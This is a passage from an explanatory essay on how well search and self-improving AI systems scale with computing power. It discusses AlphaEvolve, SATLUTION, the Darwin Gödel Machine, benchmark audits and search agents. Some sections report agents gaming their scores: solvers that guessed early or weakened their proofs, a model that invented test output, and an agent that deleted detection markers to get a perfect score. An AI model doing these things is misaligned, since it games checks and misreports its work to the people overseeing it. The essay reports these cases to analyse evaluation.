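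The experiment used simple search procedures on a tiny language, so it provides little evidence of how often real systems reach such limits. But the distinction also applies to the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine might add proved theorems to its axioms. This would shorten later proofs but would not make any new statement provable. A faster computer would likewise help the machine find proofs sooner, but only proofs that its axioms already allow. To prove anything else, the machine would need new information, either from its own observations or from people who add axioms.

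## Programs rewritten by language models under automatic scores

The Gödel machine changes its code only after it finds a proof that the change is useful. In several recent systems, a language model proposes changes to a program, and the system favours those that score well on an automatic test, which is weaker evidence than a proof. Language models have learned from a great deal of working code, so their edits are much more likely to make sense than EURISKO's swaps of one LISP function for another. More of the edits are therefore improvements, but the system still has to find out which ones.

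How hard it is to evaluate a change depends on what the system rewrites. A program separate from the system, such as a method for multiplying matrices, may have an exact test or at least a quick one. If the system rewrites the code of the agent that makes the changes, it has to estimate how well the new agent will do on many different tasks, including improving itself further.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves a program that a user supplies. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

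1. The user writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scoring function that runs a candidate and returns one or more numbers. The starting program can be very crude.
2. AlphaEvolve takes an earlier program from its database and puts it into a prompt, along with other past attempts and their scores.
3. Language models propose edits. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a slower, stronger one supplies occasional better ones.
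4. The scoring function tests each new program, and promising ones go into the database.

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of samples from a language model, so each test could take no more than 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, so Novikov and colleagues could use about 100 hours of computing to test each candidate, 300 times as much. In the formula pT/c, the higher hit rate offset the extra computing per test. AlphaEvolve can also test candidates in stages, so that a faulty program fails on a small problem before it reaches the long tests.

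AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The method students learn takes 4³ = 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7² = 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting for 56 years. Anyone can check it exactly by multiplying out the formulas and comparing the 16 results with the definition of matrix multiplication.

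Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. One improvement was an arrangement of equal spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. A program can confirm such an arrangement by calculating distances.

At Google, AlphaEvolve improved the scheduling of work in data centres, simplified a circuit, and sped up the training of the language model that it uses. The faster training is a modest form of self-improvement. The test was clear because AlphaEvolve changed the code for a fixed calculation and could time each version.

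People still have to design the test. Novikov and colleagues left out tasks that need manual experiments, and according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, customers must supply working code and their own measures of success. Designing the test can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead the system to valid solutions.

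Other groups have had similar results, which suggests that the method does not depend on one company's models. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Researchers have since used AlphaEvolve to prove new limits on how well any fast algorithm can approximate certain problems, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to code that computes on encrypted data.

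### SATLUTION

AlphaEvolve changed up to a few hundred lines of code in one file. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, extended this approach to entire satisfiability solvers, which have tens of thousands of lines in hundreds of files. Their system, SATLUTION, started from five solvers that had competed in 2024. These already contained clause learning and other techniques developed over decades.

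SATLUTION ran for 70 cycles. In each one, a planning agent studied earlier results and proposed changes, and a coding agent made them. The new solver then had to pass these tests:

- It had to compile and handle 115 easy formulas without crashing.
- On a larger set of formulas with known answers, a checker confirmed every satisfying assignment and every proof that a formula had no solution.
- If all the answers were right, the solver ran on the 400 formulas of the 2024 competition. With 800 processor nodes, this took about an hour.

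The correctness tests are exact, and they caught four versions that gave wrong answers or invalid proofs. Another 11 versions crashed on some formulas, and nine more were much slower than before. SATLUTION dropped all 24.

The speed test is less reliable and takes far more computing. If one run of a leading solver takes about 150 hours, as estimated earlier, 70 cycles would take a single processor more than a year.

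Yu and colleagues then ran the evolved solvers on the 400 formulas of the 2025 competition, which SATLUTION had never used:

| Solver | Formulas solved |
|---|---|
| Three best evolved solvers | 347, 345 and 344 |
| 2025 winner | 334 |
| 2025 runner-up | 331 |

The winner solved only 327 formulas in the official competition, because the machines were different, but the top three finished in the same order in both sets of runs. The best evolved solver's lead of 13 formulas is probably real. If it solved 20 formulas that the winner missed and missed seven that the winner solved, two equally good solvers would split those 27 formulas at least this unevenly only about 2% of the time. If Yu and colleagues picked their three best solvers by these same results, the lead is somewhat inflated.

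The agents also tried to raise their scores in unhelpful ways. Yu and colleagues had written rules specifying what a correct solver must do and which shortcuts to avoid. In a trial of 20 cycles without these rules, seven versions failed and eight became much slower. Some changes made the solver stop early and guess that a formula was satisfiable, and others weakened the proofs it had to supply. The exact checks could reject these versions, but each one wasted a cycle.

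No such check existed for speed, so Yu and colleagues withheld the competition's PAR-2 score until after cycle 33. They feared the agents would find odd tricks that improved the score but not the solver. The choice of score changed what the agents worked on. While the main measure was the number of formulas solved, they improved the solver mostly on unsatisfiable formulas. Once PAR-2 was introduced, they shifted to satisfiable ones, where faster solving lowered the score most.

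SATLUTION also modified part of itself, adding rules for its agents after each cycle based on new kinds of failure. Agents that relied only on rules they had written themselves did consistently worse than those that started with rules written by humans. It is hard to tell which changes to the solvers mattered, because SATLUTION added more than 10,000 lines of code whose effects overlap.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

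*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that edits its own code. The system tests each new version on programming tasks.

Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source Python projects. The agent reads a description of a problem and changes the project's code. Hidden tests then check whether it succeeded. Zhang and colleagues also used Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

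The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Its language model stayed the same throughout, so it could change only the surrounding code. Each of the 80 rounds had three steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. **Change it.** Another language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement. The parent then edits its own code to make the improvement.
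3. **Test the result.** The new agent attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and is one of the two best so far, it attempts another 140.

The archive keeps every agent that can still edit code, even if its score is poor. The chance of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it has solved and n is the number of working versions it has already produced. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four such offspring gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that solves 30% and has none gets 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to have the next turn.

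On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the best agent solved 50.0%, compared with 20.0% for the original agent and 51.0% for a leading human-designed open-source agent. Many of the changes were practical, such as letting the agent view part of a file instead of all of it. Others made the agent try a task several times and pick the best attempt, which takes more computation per task.

A rise of 30 points is too large to be luck, since the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points if both scores come from 200 tasks. The evolved agent also outperformed the original when both used a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 59.5% against 19.0%.

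The results on Polyglot were weaker. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection, but 30.7% on the full set, where the original scored 14.2%. The optimizer's curse would produce such a drop, but with only 50 tasks it could also be chance. The Polyglot agent also raised other models' scores only slightly, from 32.0% to 33.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 35.6% to 36.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

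Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always choose the highest-scoring parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive had the largest effect. Without it, one bad change that passes the basic test becomes the starting point for everything that follows. The archive lets the system return to an older agent, or build on one that looks worse for a while. The score dropped twice in the best agent's ancestry.

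The evidence that agents became better at improving themselves is weaker. The complete system beat the version with a fixed modifier by 11 points, a little over two standard errors with 200 tasks each. A larger share of the agents it produced could still edit code, 51.3% compared with 32.5%. But a second run might have given a different gap. Zhang and colleagues repeated the complete system three times on Polyglot, with similar results, but a run on SWE-bench Verified took about two weeks and cost $22,000. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) studied comparable systems and concluded that the gains rarely justified the cost.

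### How many tasks a small gain needs

Most of that money went on finding out how good each agent was. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, or nearly $6 per task. When the pass rate is near 50%, the formula 16σ²/Δ² from the first section becomes 4/Δ² tasks per version. The table gives the smallest gain that a test of each size would detect four times in five, and the cost at the same price per task:

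| Tasks per version | Detectable gain | Cost per version |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 26 points | $350 |
| 200 | 14 points | $1,200 |
| 400 | 10 points | $2,300 |
| 500 | 9 points | $2,900 |
| 10,000 | 2 points | $58,000 |

Even with all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a tester would usually miss a gain of five points. To reach 10,000 results, the tester would have to run every task 20 times. That would average out the randomness in the agent's answers, but the score would still depend on which 500 tasks are in the benchmark.

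The Darwin Gödel Machine's threshold of 40% on 60 tasks is a rough filter, because an agent that would solve 35% of such tasks in the long run has about a one in six chance of passing it. The archive limits the damage, since a wrong score changes how often the system chooses an agent but does not remove the alternatives.

A tester can save a lot of work by giving both versions the same tasks. Some tasks are easy and some are nearly impossible, and when each version gets a different sample, one of them may simply have the easier set. On shared tasks, only those that exactly one version solves affect the comparison. Let d be the share of such tasks. Each task then counts as +1, −1 or 0, with a variance of d − Δ², and the requirement is about

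n = 8(d − Δ²)/Δ²

tasks. Suppose that the new version alone solves 6% of the tasks and the old version alone solves 4%. Then d is 10%, and detecting the gain of two points takes about 2,000 tasks instead of 10,000. The saving depends on the two versions agreeing on most tasks. If success were a coin flip every time, d would be 50% and the tester would need 10,000 again.

*Beneath the Surface* (2026) compares 16 agents, each the best produced by an evolutionary method, with the versions they started from. All of them attempted the same tasks eight times, for nearly 15,000 runs in total. The researchers measured reliability (how consistently an agent succeeded) and coverage (the range of tasks it could solve). Eight of the evolved agents were better on both measures, three were worse on both, four gained on one and lost on the other, and one became more reliable with the same coverage. Selection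 by score improved agents more often than it made them worse, but a high score during the search did not guarantee a better agent.

### A perfect score without a solution

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which more tasks would not have helped. The language model in their agents sometimes wrote out a command and its results as ordinary text without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, but the tests had never run and the model had made up their output.

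Zhang and colleagues used a separate run to test whether the Darwin Gödel Machine could stop the model from faking tool use. The program's log put markers around every real use of a tool. When the model imitated the log, it copied the markers too, so a marker in the model's own text revealed a fake. Each agent attempted three tasks and received up to two points per task for avoiding fakes and using real tools.

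One agent reached an average score of 1.67 by honest means, such as removing invented results from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, but it had deleted the markers from the log, against its instructions. The detector therefore found nothing, although the model could still invent results.

This resembles H59, the EURISKO heuristic that gave itself credit for other heuristics' discoveries. A search that simply kept the highest score would select the agent that cheated over the one that didn't. Zhang and colleagues found the trick by reading the code. They had already hidden the scoring functions from the agents, because such tricks were more common when the functions were visible.

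### What an agent's score leaves out

An accurate score can also measure the wrong thing. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that agents better at programming tasks will be better at improving their own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing the scores that guide such systems with how good an agent's descendants eventually became. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system called SICA, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean none.

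Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges an agent by its whole family. It adds up all the tasks that the agent and its descendants have solved and divides by the number they have attempted. Consider two agents with invented results:

| | Own result | Results of two descendants | Family score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50 of 100 | 30 and 30 of 100 | 37% |
| Agent B | 40 of 100 | 55 and 60 of 100 | 52% |

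A system that selects agents by their individual scores would build on A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses a family score, would usually build on B or its descendants. The family score correlated with long-term improvement at 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. It is also less noisy than an individual score because it combines the results of several agents.

Like EURISKO's tests of heuristics, this kind of evaluation is slow. A new agent has no descendants, so the system has to use computing time to produce some before it has much evidence of the agent's promise.

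The Darwin Gödel Machine gives each new agent a fixed set of tasks, even if the agent fails the first nine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine saves time here by deciding after every task whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one. It mostly tests agents that look good, but uses some randomness so that agents with few results also get tested.

At the end, it picks an agent that has done well on enough tasks, using a cautious estimate of each agent's true success rate, near the bottom of the plausible range. At a 5% level, an agent that solved three out of three tasks would get an estimate of 47%, while one that solved 45 out of 60 would get about 65%. This protects against the optimizer's curse.

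Wang and colleagues report a best score of 56.67% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 53.33% and 50% for the two other systems, and say that their system needed 2.38 times less processor time. On a test of 60 tasks, each score would be only two tasks above the next, so the better prediction of descendants is stronger evidence for the method than the final scores. In another test, with different tasks and a stronger language model, the evolved agent matched the best officially checked human-designed agents.

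Researchers have since let agents change more of the system. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit its archive or its way of choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a 2026 system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and it improved in several fields. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) is another successor for coding agents. A program that can edit its own improvement procedure needs a longer test, because a better procedure can be judged only by the changes it later produces.

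### When the benchmark is wrong

Both Gödel-machine systems relied on SWE-bench Verified, whose tests turned out to contain many errors. OpenAI, which had published the benchmark in 2024, announced in February 2026 that it would stop using it. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited problems.

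The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests required particular details of the solution and rejected other programs that worked. For example, a test might require a function name that the description never mentioned.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. OpenAI noted that the best models had gone from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The remaining gap was therefore a poor measure of their ability.

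These faults bias the scores, because a narrow test rejects the same correct program every time. A problem that no agent can pass lowers every score equally, but a problem that can be passed only by guessing a hidden detail favors agents whose guesses match what the test's author had in mind. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, which rewards memory over skill.

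Neither fault invalidates the main result of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its original and evolved agents used the same language model, and therefore the same training data, and the agent that evolved on SWE-bench Verified doubled the original's score on Polyglot. But the audit shows that a widely used automatic test can contain errors for a year and a half before anyone measures them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

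OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. After a later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

### Research with and without a clear measure

If evaluation is what limits self-improvement, AI agents should do better at research tasks with a clear measure of success than at tasks without one. Recent results fit this prediction.

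Making the code that trains an AI model run faster is a task with a clear measure. An agent can run the code after every change and check whether it took less time. Anthropic reports that its Claude models sped up such code by a factor of about three in May 2025 and about 52 in April 2026.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on tasks without an automatic score. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose answers the agents could not have seen, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

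The contrast is only suggestive, because the tasks differed in much more than how they were evaluated. Speeding up a program mostly requires known engineering techniques, while an open research question may also require a new idea. Agents that rarely have such ideas would fail even if they could test them perfectly. Two papers are also a very small sample, and the graders, who knew the field well, had their own answers in mind. Anthropic sells the models it measured, and its figures follow one task over time, while Kirgis and colleagues tested agents at a single moment.

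Measurements of speed can also be unreliable. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examined three benchmarks in which agents try to make software faster, running the benchmarks' own 740 reference solutions three times on each of four cloud machines. In one benchmark, 411 of 498 tasks stayed valid in every run, but in the other two only 39 of 102 and 11 of 140 did. Cui, Ma and Xie (2026), in *PERFOPT-Bench*, found that some large speed-ups came from shortcuts that worked only on the benchmark. A speed-up figure like 52 times therefore needs a check that the faster program still does the same job.

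Access to a test is not enough by itself. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), agents had to build other agents and could call an evaluation system as they worked. The number of calls was a surprisingly weak predictor of the final result's quality. The total time the agents worked and the average time between calls predicted it much better. This is only a correlation, but it may mean that the work between tests matters more than the number of tests.

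A more direct experiment would give the same agents the same research question twice, once with an automatic score for partial progress and once without. If the agents did much better with the score, that would be good evidence that evaluation was the obstacle.

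## What the cases share and where they differ

Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from comparing the seven kinds of program:

| Case | What it proposes | What tests it | Cost per test | Exact? | Informative before the end? | Who supplies the test | Response to more computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Moves | Scores from looking ahead | Microseconds per position | Only for finished games | Yes | Programmers, or training on games | Steady gains, smaller at greater depth |
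| Satisfiability solvers | Assignments | The formula's clauses | At most one pass through the formula | Yes | Yes, at every conflict | The formula itself | Large gains, mostly for newer algorithms |
| Theorem provers | Proofs | A proof checker | Usually less than the search | Yes | Weakly, until provers learned guidance | People who state the theorem | Uneven gains |
| EURISKO | Designs, concepts and heuristics | Simulated battles, or its own ratings | Minutes for a fleet, hours for a heuristic | No | Rarely | Lenat and the program | Strong fleets, few useful heuristics |
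| Planners that learn rules | Control rules | Time saved on sample problems | Dozens to thousands of problems | No | Partly | People who choose the problems | More reliable choice of rules |
| Gödel machine | Rewrites of its own code | A proof of higher expected utility | Short check, enormous search for the proof | Yes, if the axioms are true | No | People who write the axioms | No practical version to measure |
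| Programs rewritten by language models | Changes to code | Automatic scores | Seconds to about 100 hours of computing | For some tasks | Yes for separate programs, weakly for agents | People who write the scoring function | Gains over dozens of rounds |

Methods gained most from faster computers when their tests let them learn something from candidates that were unfinished or had failed. Methods whose tests needed little computing also tended to improve, but this match is weaker, since AlphaEvolve made progress with tests that took up to 100 hours of computing. The exactness of the tests does not separate the methods that improved from those that stalled. The Gödel machine has the strictest test in the table but no practical version, while chess programs improved for decades with scores that were often wrong.

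Seven cases are too few to prove this, and anyone who fills in the table already knows which methods did well. Either yes or no would be a defensible entry for planners, because COMPOSER could reject a harmful rule early but could not identify which rules would work well together. A stronger check is to look for methods that had an exact test that took little computing and still did badly, and for methods that did well without such a test.

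### Exact tests that were not enough

Minsky pointed out in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, an early survey of the field, that any problem with a test for solutions is trivial in one sense, because a program can try every possibility until one passes. In practice this takes far too long. He estimated that a game of chess has about 10¹²⁰ paths. Even a computer made from all the particles in the galaxy could not search them, so he did not expect better hardware alone to solve such problems.

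Minsky also considered a device that always identifies the better of two attempts. On its own, this device is no better than exhaustive search, because the program still needs a way to choose its next attempt from the results. A hiker in fog can climb a hill with only an altimeter because neighbouring points have similar heights. If heights were scattered at random, the altimeter would be just as accurate but would not help the hiker find the top.

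In many difficult problems, most small changes to a candidate make no difference to its score, and the rest make a large difference. Minsky called this the mesa phenomenon, after the steep-sided hills with flat tops. A search that takes small steps across a flat region gets no information about which changes lead toward a better score.

Go has always had an exact test, because the rules determine the score of any finished game, but the methods that worked for chess did poorly at Go. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess. Even with perfect move ordering, each extra ply multiplies the work of alpha-beta by about 16 instead of six, so a computer a thousand times as fast can search only two or three plies deeper. Programmers also had no quick and reliable way to score an unfinished game, because whether a group of stones survives may depend on much later moves.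 When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, good amateurs could still beat the best Go programs. Faster computers became much more useful after 2006, when programs began to score positions by playing many partly random games to the end and averaging the exact results. AlphaGo, which combined this kind of search with neural networks, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016.

### Friedberg's program-writing machine

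In the summer of 1957 Richard Friedberg, a medical student working at IBM, tried to make a computer learn to write its own programs. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* reports that he used an IBM 704 to simulate a simple computer called Herman, along with a "teacher" and a "learner". The method worked as follows:

1. The system generated a random program of 64 instructions.
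2. Herman ran the program on a tiny task, such as calculating the AND of two bits, which is 1 only if both bits are 1.
3. The system recorded whether the result was right.
4. After a success, each instruction in the program became more likely to appear again in the same position.

Friedberg wanted to fill each position, over many trials, with the instruction that had most often been part of a successful program. The test was quick, and the correct answer was always known. Two bits have only four possible combinations, so a tester could check a finished program on all of them.

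*Some experiments in machine learning* (1959) reports that Friedberg's machine made several hundred thousand errors before its first success, on one of the simplest tasks he could imagine. According to Minsky, learning took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. Friedberg told The Harvard Crimson that the machine had succeeded on its problems, "but I am not satisfied by the way it came about".

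The machine did poorly partly because it changed only one instruction at a time. If a program fails, most programs that differ from it by one instruction will also fail. The machine therefore spent much of its time on programs nearly identical to ones that had already failed, while a completely random program would at least have been a fresh attempt.

Minsky thought that credit assignment, or deciding which parts of a successful candidate deserve the credit, was also a problem. Suppose a task needs particular instructions in three positions of a 64-instruction program, and each position could hold any of 16 instructions. Only one program in 16³ = 4,096 will work, and a program with two of the three instructions scores no better than a program with none. When a program succeeds, the other 61 instructions get as much credit as the three that the task needed. Minsky argued that credit should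 go to groups of instructions that work together, such as subroutines.

Games have the same problem, because one win or loss may depend on a huge number of decisions. Minsky pointed out that Samuel's checkers program got around it by learning something at every move. Friedberg's machine could learn nothing from a half-finished program.

Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve the method in *A Learning Machine*. They compared machines that scored individual instructions with machines that did not, and concluded that scoring could help. According to Minsky, the improved machine still did slightly worse than chance, even after the researchers gave it some useful instructions to start with. He thought the changes had helped only by making the search more random, and that a learning method should at least beat chance before anyone called it a success.

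Dividing a problem into parts and solving them in order worked, and Minsky notes that this demonstration used no reinforcement of instructions. Suppose each of two small tasks takes 300,000 attempts. A program that can test only the combined result will need about 300,000² = 90 billion attempts, while one that can test each part separately will need 600,000. The separate tests are no more exact than the combined one, but they let the program detect when it has solved one of the two parts.

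### The same theorems with much less search

Unguided proof search also has an exact test, but it would take far too long to reach most interesting theorems.

The choice of search method can make a large difference even when the test stays the same. Minsky recounts that the logician Hao Wang criticized the Logic Theorist, having shown that other methods could prove the same theorems with far less computing. Wang's approach was also certain to find a proof of any provable statement in that branch of logic, while the Logic Theorist could miss some. The Logic Theorist's designers had tried several ways to guide its search, such as learning which earlier theorems were most useful, but none greatly improved its overall efficiency.

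Wang's program was faster than the Logic Theorist on the problems he chose, but Minsky expected it to slow down badly on harder ones because, unlike the Logic Theorist, it could not reuse earlier results. Both programs could verify with certainty that a finished proof was correct, so the test does not explain the difference in speed.

### Genetic programming

Genetic programming applies a form of natural selection to computer programs. It starts with a population of random programs and scores each on a task. It produces a new generation by copying, mutating and recombining mostly the better ones, and repeats the process. The computer scientist John Koza did much to develop the method.

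In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, Koza (2010) lists 76 results that he considers as good as human work. A result could qualify, for example, by matching a patented invention, being publishable as new science, or doing well in a contest against people or programs written by people. The list includes an antenna for a NASA mission and a design for a telescope eyepiece. In 31 cases, genetic programming produced something that reproduced the function of a patented invention, infringed a patent, or was new enough to patent.

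Some of these results, such as a network that sorts seven items in 16 steps, had exact tests. Such a network is correct if it sorts every sequence of seven zeros and ones, so 2⁷ = 128 trials are enough to confirm it. Other results had only approximate tests. A simulated antenna may perform differently from a real one, and a soccer program's score depends on its opponents.

Koza reports that both the production of such results and their complexity broadly followed the growth of computing power. *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence* goes further and claims that the results became more substantial with each of five roughly tenfold increases in computer time. This would mean that a method can benefit from faster computers even without an exact test. It would also mean that each step forward took about ten times as much computer time as the one before, or about 100,000 times as much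 over all five.

The evidence for this claim is weak. Koza compiled the list himself and was an author of many of the results. The list includes 16 results from 2005 but only 15 from the next four years combined, although computers kept getting faster. Six of the 2005 results were lens systems that a single team reinvented. An annual competition for human-competitive results began in 2004, which may also have affected the numbers. Whether the later results are more substantial is partly a matter of opinion.

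Even if Koza is right, genetic programming depended on tests that a computer could run without help and that usually gave partial credit. An electronic filter that blocks some unwanted frequencies can score better than one that blocks none, so selection can favor partial improvements long before a good filter appears. Many of the results also used a representation suited to gradual change. Koza and others bred instructions for building a circuit step by step, often starting from a single wire, rather than breeding circuits directly.

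A genetic program can also evolve its mutation operators, the rules it uses to change other programs. Like one of EURISKO's heuristics, an operator takes much longer to test than the things it produces. Suppose 1% of one operator's changes are improvements, compared with 2% of another's. By the formula 16σ²/Δ², the program would have to test about 2,400 offspring from each operator to detect the difference reliably.

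Evolving the operators along with the candidates works well when the operators are simple. In evolution strategies, a related family of methods that search for good numerical values, each candidate often has its own mutation size, which evolves with it. It is less clear how much evolution helps with operators that rewrite code. The Darwin Gödel Machine did better when agents edited themselves than when the original agent made all the changes, but the difference could be partly due to chance.

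### When checking is easier than searching

Experiments with web-search agents provide a more direct test of the evaluation explanation, because the same language model can face some questions whose answers are easy to check and others whose answers are not. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, compared the work of finding an answer with the work of checking one. They counted how often the agent called its search tool. These are the averages for a model called GLM-4.5 on three sets of questions:

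| Question set | Searches to find an answer | Searches to check an answer |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 75.3 | 18.0 |
| BrowseComp-zh (Chinese) | 48.3 | 9.0 |
| GAIA | 17.4 | 10.6 |

BrowseComp questions list several obscure facts about something the agent has to identify. For one question, the agent has to find a video game from 1992 using several facts about its series, including that the first game appeared in a famous record book. The agent has thousands of games to consider, but it can check each one with only a few searches.

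Zeng and colleagues then tried two ways of spending extra computing on BrowseComp. One was to let the agent make more attempts and choose the most common answer. The other was to use the same model as a checker and give more weight to answers that passed more of its checks:

| Method | Accuracy | Extra searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Most common of 8 answers | 35.7% | None |
| Most common of 32 answers | 40.8% | About 560 |
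| 8 answers, weighted by a checker | 45% | About 100 |

Checking produced a larger gain with less than a fifth of the extra searches. With only 100 questions in the experiment, each score has a standard error of roughly five percentage points, so the exact differences are uncertain. But a second model, K2, showed the same pattern. Its accuracy rose from about 10% to 18% with about 77 extra searches for checking, and to only 15.2% with about 370 extra searches for new answers.

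Checking helped much less on xbench-DeepSearch, where it took about as much work as finding an answer. For example, one question is how many tokens, or pieces of text, a particular AI model can handle at once. To confirm a possible answer, an agent must still find the same page it would need to answer the question. With GLM-4.5, checking raised accuracy from 67.61% to 68.0%, which is too small a change to count as a gain.

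This supports the evaluation explanation, but the question sets also differ in subject and difficulty. Checking can still help a little when it doesn't take much less computation than searching. In *FineVerify*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model divide each question into separate conditions and check every answer against each one. With four attempts per question, this raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on xbench-DeepSearch to 53%, compared with 46% for choosing the most common answer. But choosing the answer in which the model had expressed the most confidence gave 52%, so the separate checks did only one point better than a method that needed no extra searches.

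### Hit rate as a rival explanation

A rival explanation is that success depends more on proposing good candidates than on testing them. Lenat's view that the wrong representation held EURISKO back is one version of this. In the formula pT/c, raising the hit rate by a factor of ten has the same effect as cutting the resources used per test to a tenth, and a hit rate of 100% would make testing unnecessary.

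The search agents provide some evidence for this explanation. Zhao and colleagues measured how often their method chose a correct answer when at least one of the candidates was correct. Combining this with GPT-5-mini's overall accuracy shows where it lost points:

| Outcome with four attempts | BrowseComp-Plus | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a correct answer | 60.5% | 53% |
| Had a correct answer but chose a wrong one | 0.5% | 13% |
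| Had no correct answer to choose | 39% | 34% |

On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, even a perfect checker could have added only half a point. Almost all the errors were on questions for which the agent had never proposed a correct answer.

More attempts can raise the chance that one of the answers is right, but the agent benefits only if it can recognise the right one. When Zhao and colleagues increased the number of attempts on BrowseComp-Plus from one to 16 and used their checks to choose an answer, accuracy rose from 49.5% to 70%. Choosing the most common answer gave almost no improvement, because a correct answer often appeared only once or twice among many wrong ones.

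Hit rate also affects how accurate a test has to be. Suppose that a noisy test accepts 80% of real improvements and 2.5% of useless changes, as in the earlier example of a program testing changes to itself:

| Share of proposed changes that are improvements | Share of accepted changes that are improvements |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 24% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 97% |

This rough test can keep out most of the bad proposals if half of all proposals are good, but nearly everything the program accepts will be useless if only one in a thousand is good. Language models propose good changes more often, so they can make self-modification more practical even with the same test.

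A search method can succeed with a low hit rate if its test is reliable. Stockfish's developers kept only about 1.5% of the changes they tested for version 15, but the program still improved. A good source of candidates is not enough if the test is poor. The clearest evidence that hit rate cannot be the whole explanation comes from COMPOSER and PRODIGY, which proposed rules in the same way. In AB-WORLD, the rules COMPOSER chose made the planner faster, while the rules PRODIGY chose made it slower.

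The two explanations are also hard to separate completely, because a good test can raise the hit rate. Satisfiability solvers learn from conflicts and AlphaProof learned from checked proofs, so earlier tests improved later candidates. Friedberg's machine was also designed to learn from its results, but a success did not show which instructions were responsible.

Good candidates can also come from outside the search. Winker's shortcut made the Robbins problem easier for EQP, and language models learned to write code largely from programs that people had written. Minsky recommended giving a learning program increasingly difficult problems, so that it could solve each new one by combining methods it already had. This would raise the hit rate on the harder problems without changing how the program tests a solution.

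### A narrower claim

Fast, exact evaluation was neither necessary nor sufficient for search methods to improve with computing power. Chess programs did well without exact scores for most positions, and Friedberg's machine did badly even though its test was exact and its tasks were tiny.

A narrower version of the evaluation explanation fits the evidence better. A search method is likely to keep improving with computing power if it can run its tests automatically, the tests do not systematically favour bad candidates, and the results help it find better candidates. A test can be slow or noisy if the hit rate is high enough to compensate. If the results give no useful guidance, a faster computer will help only until the search has found the few good candidates that are easy to find.

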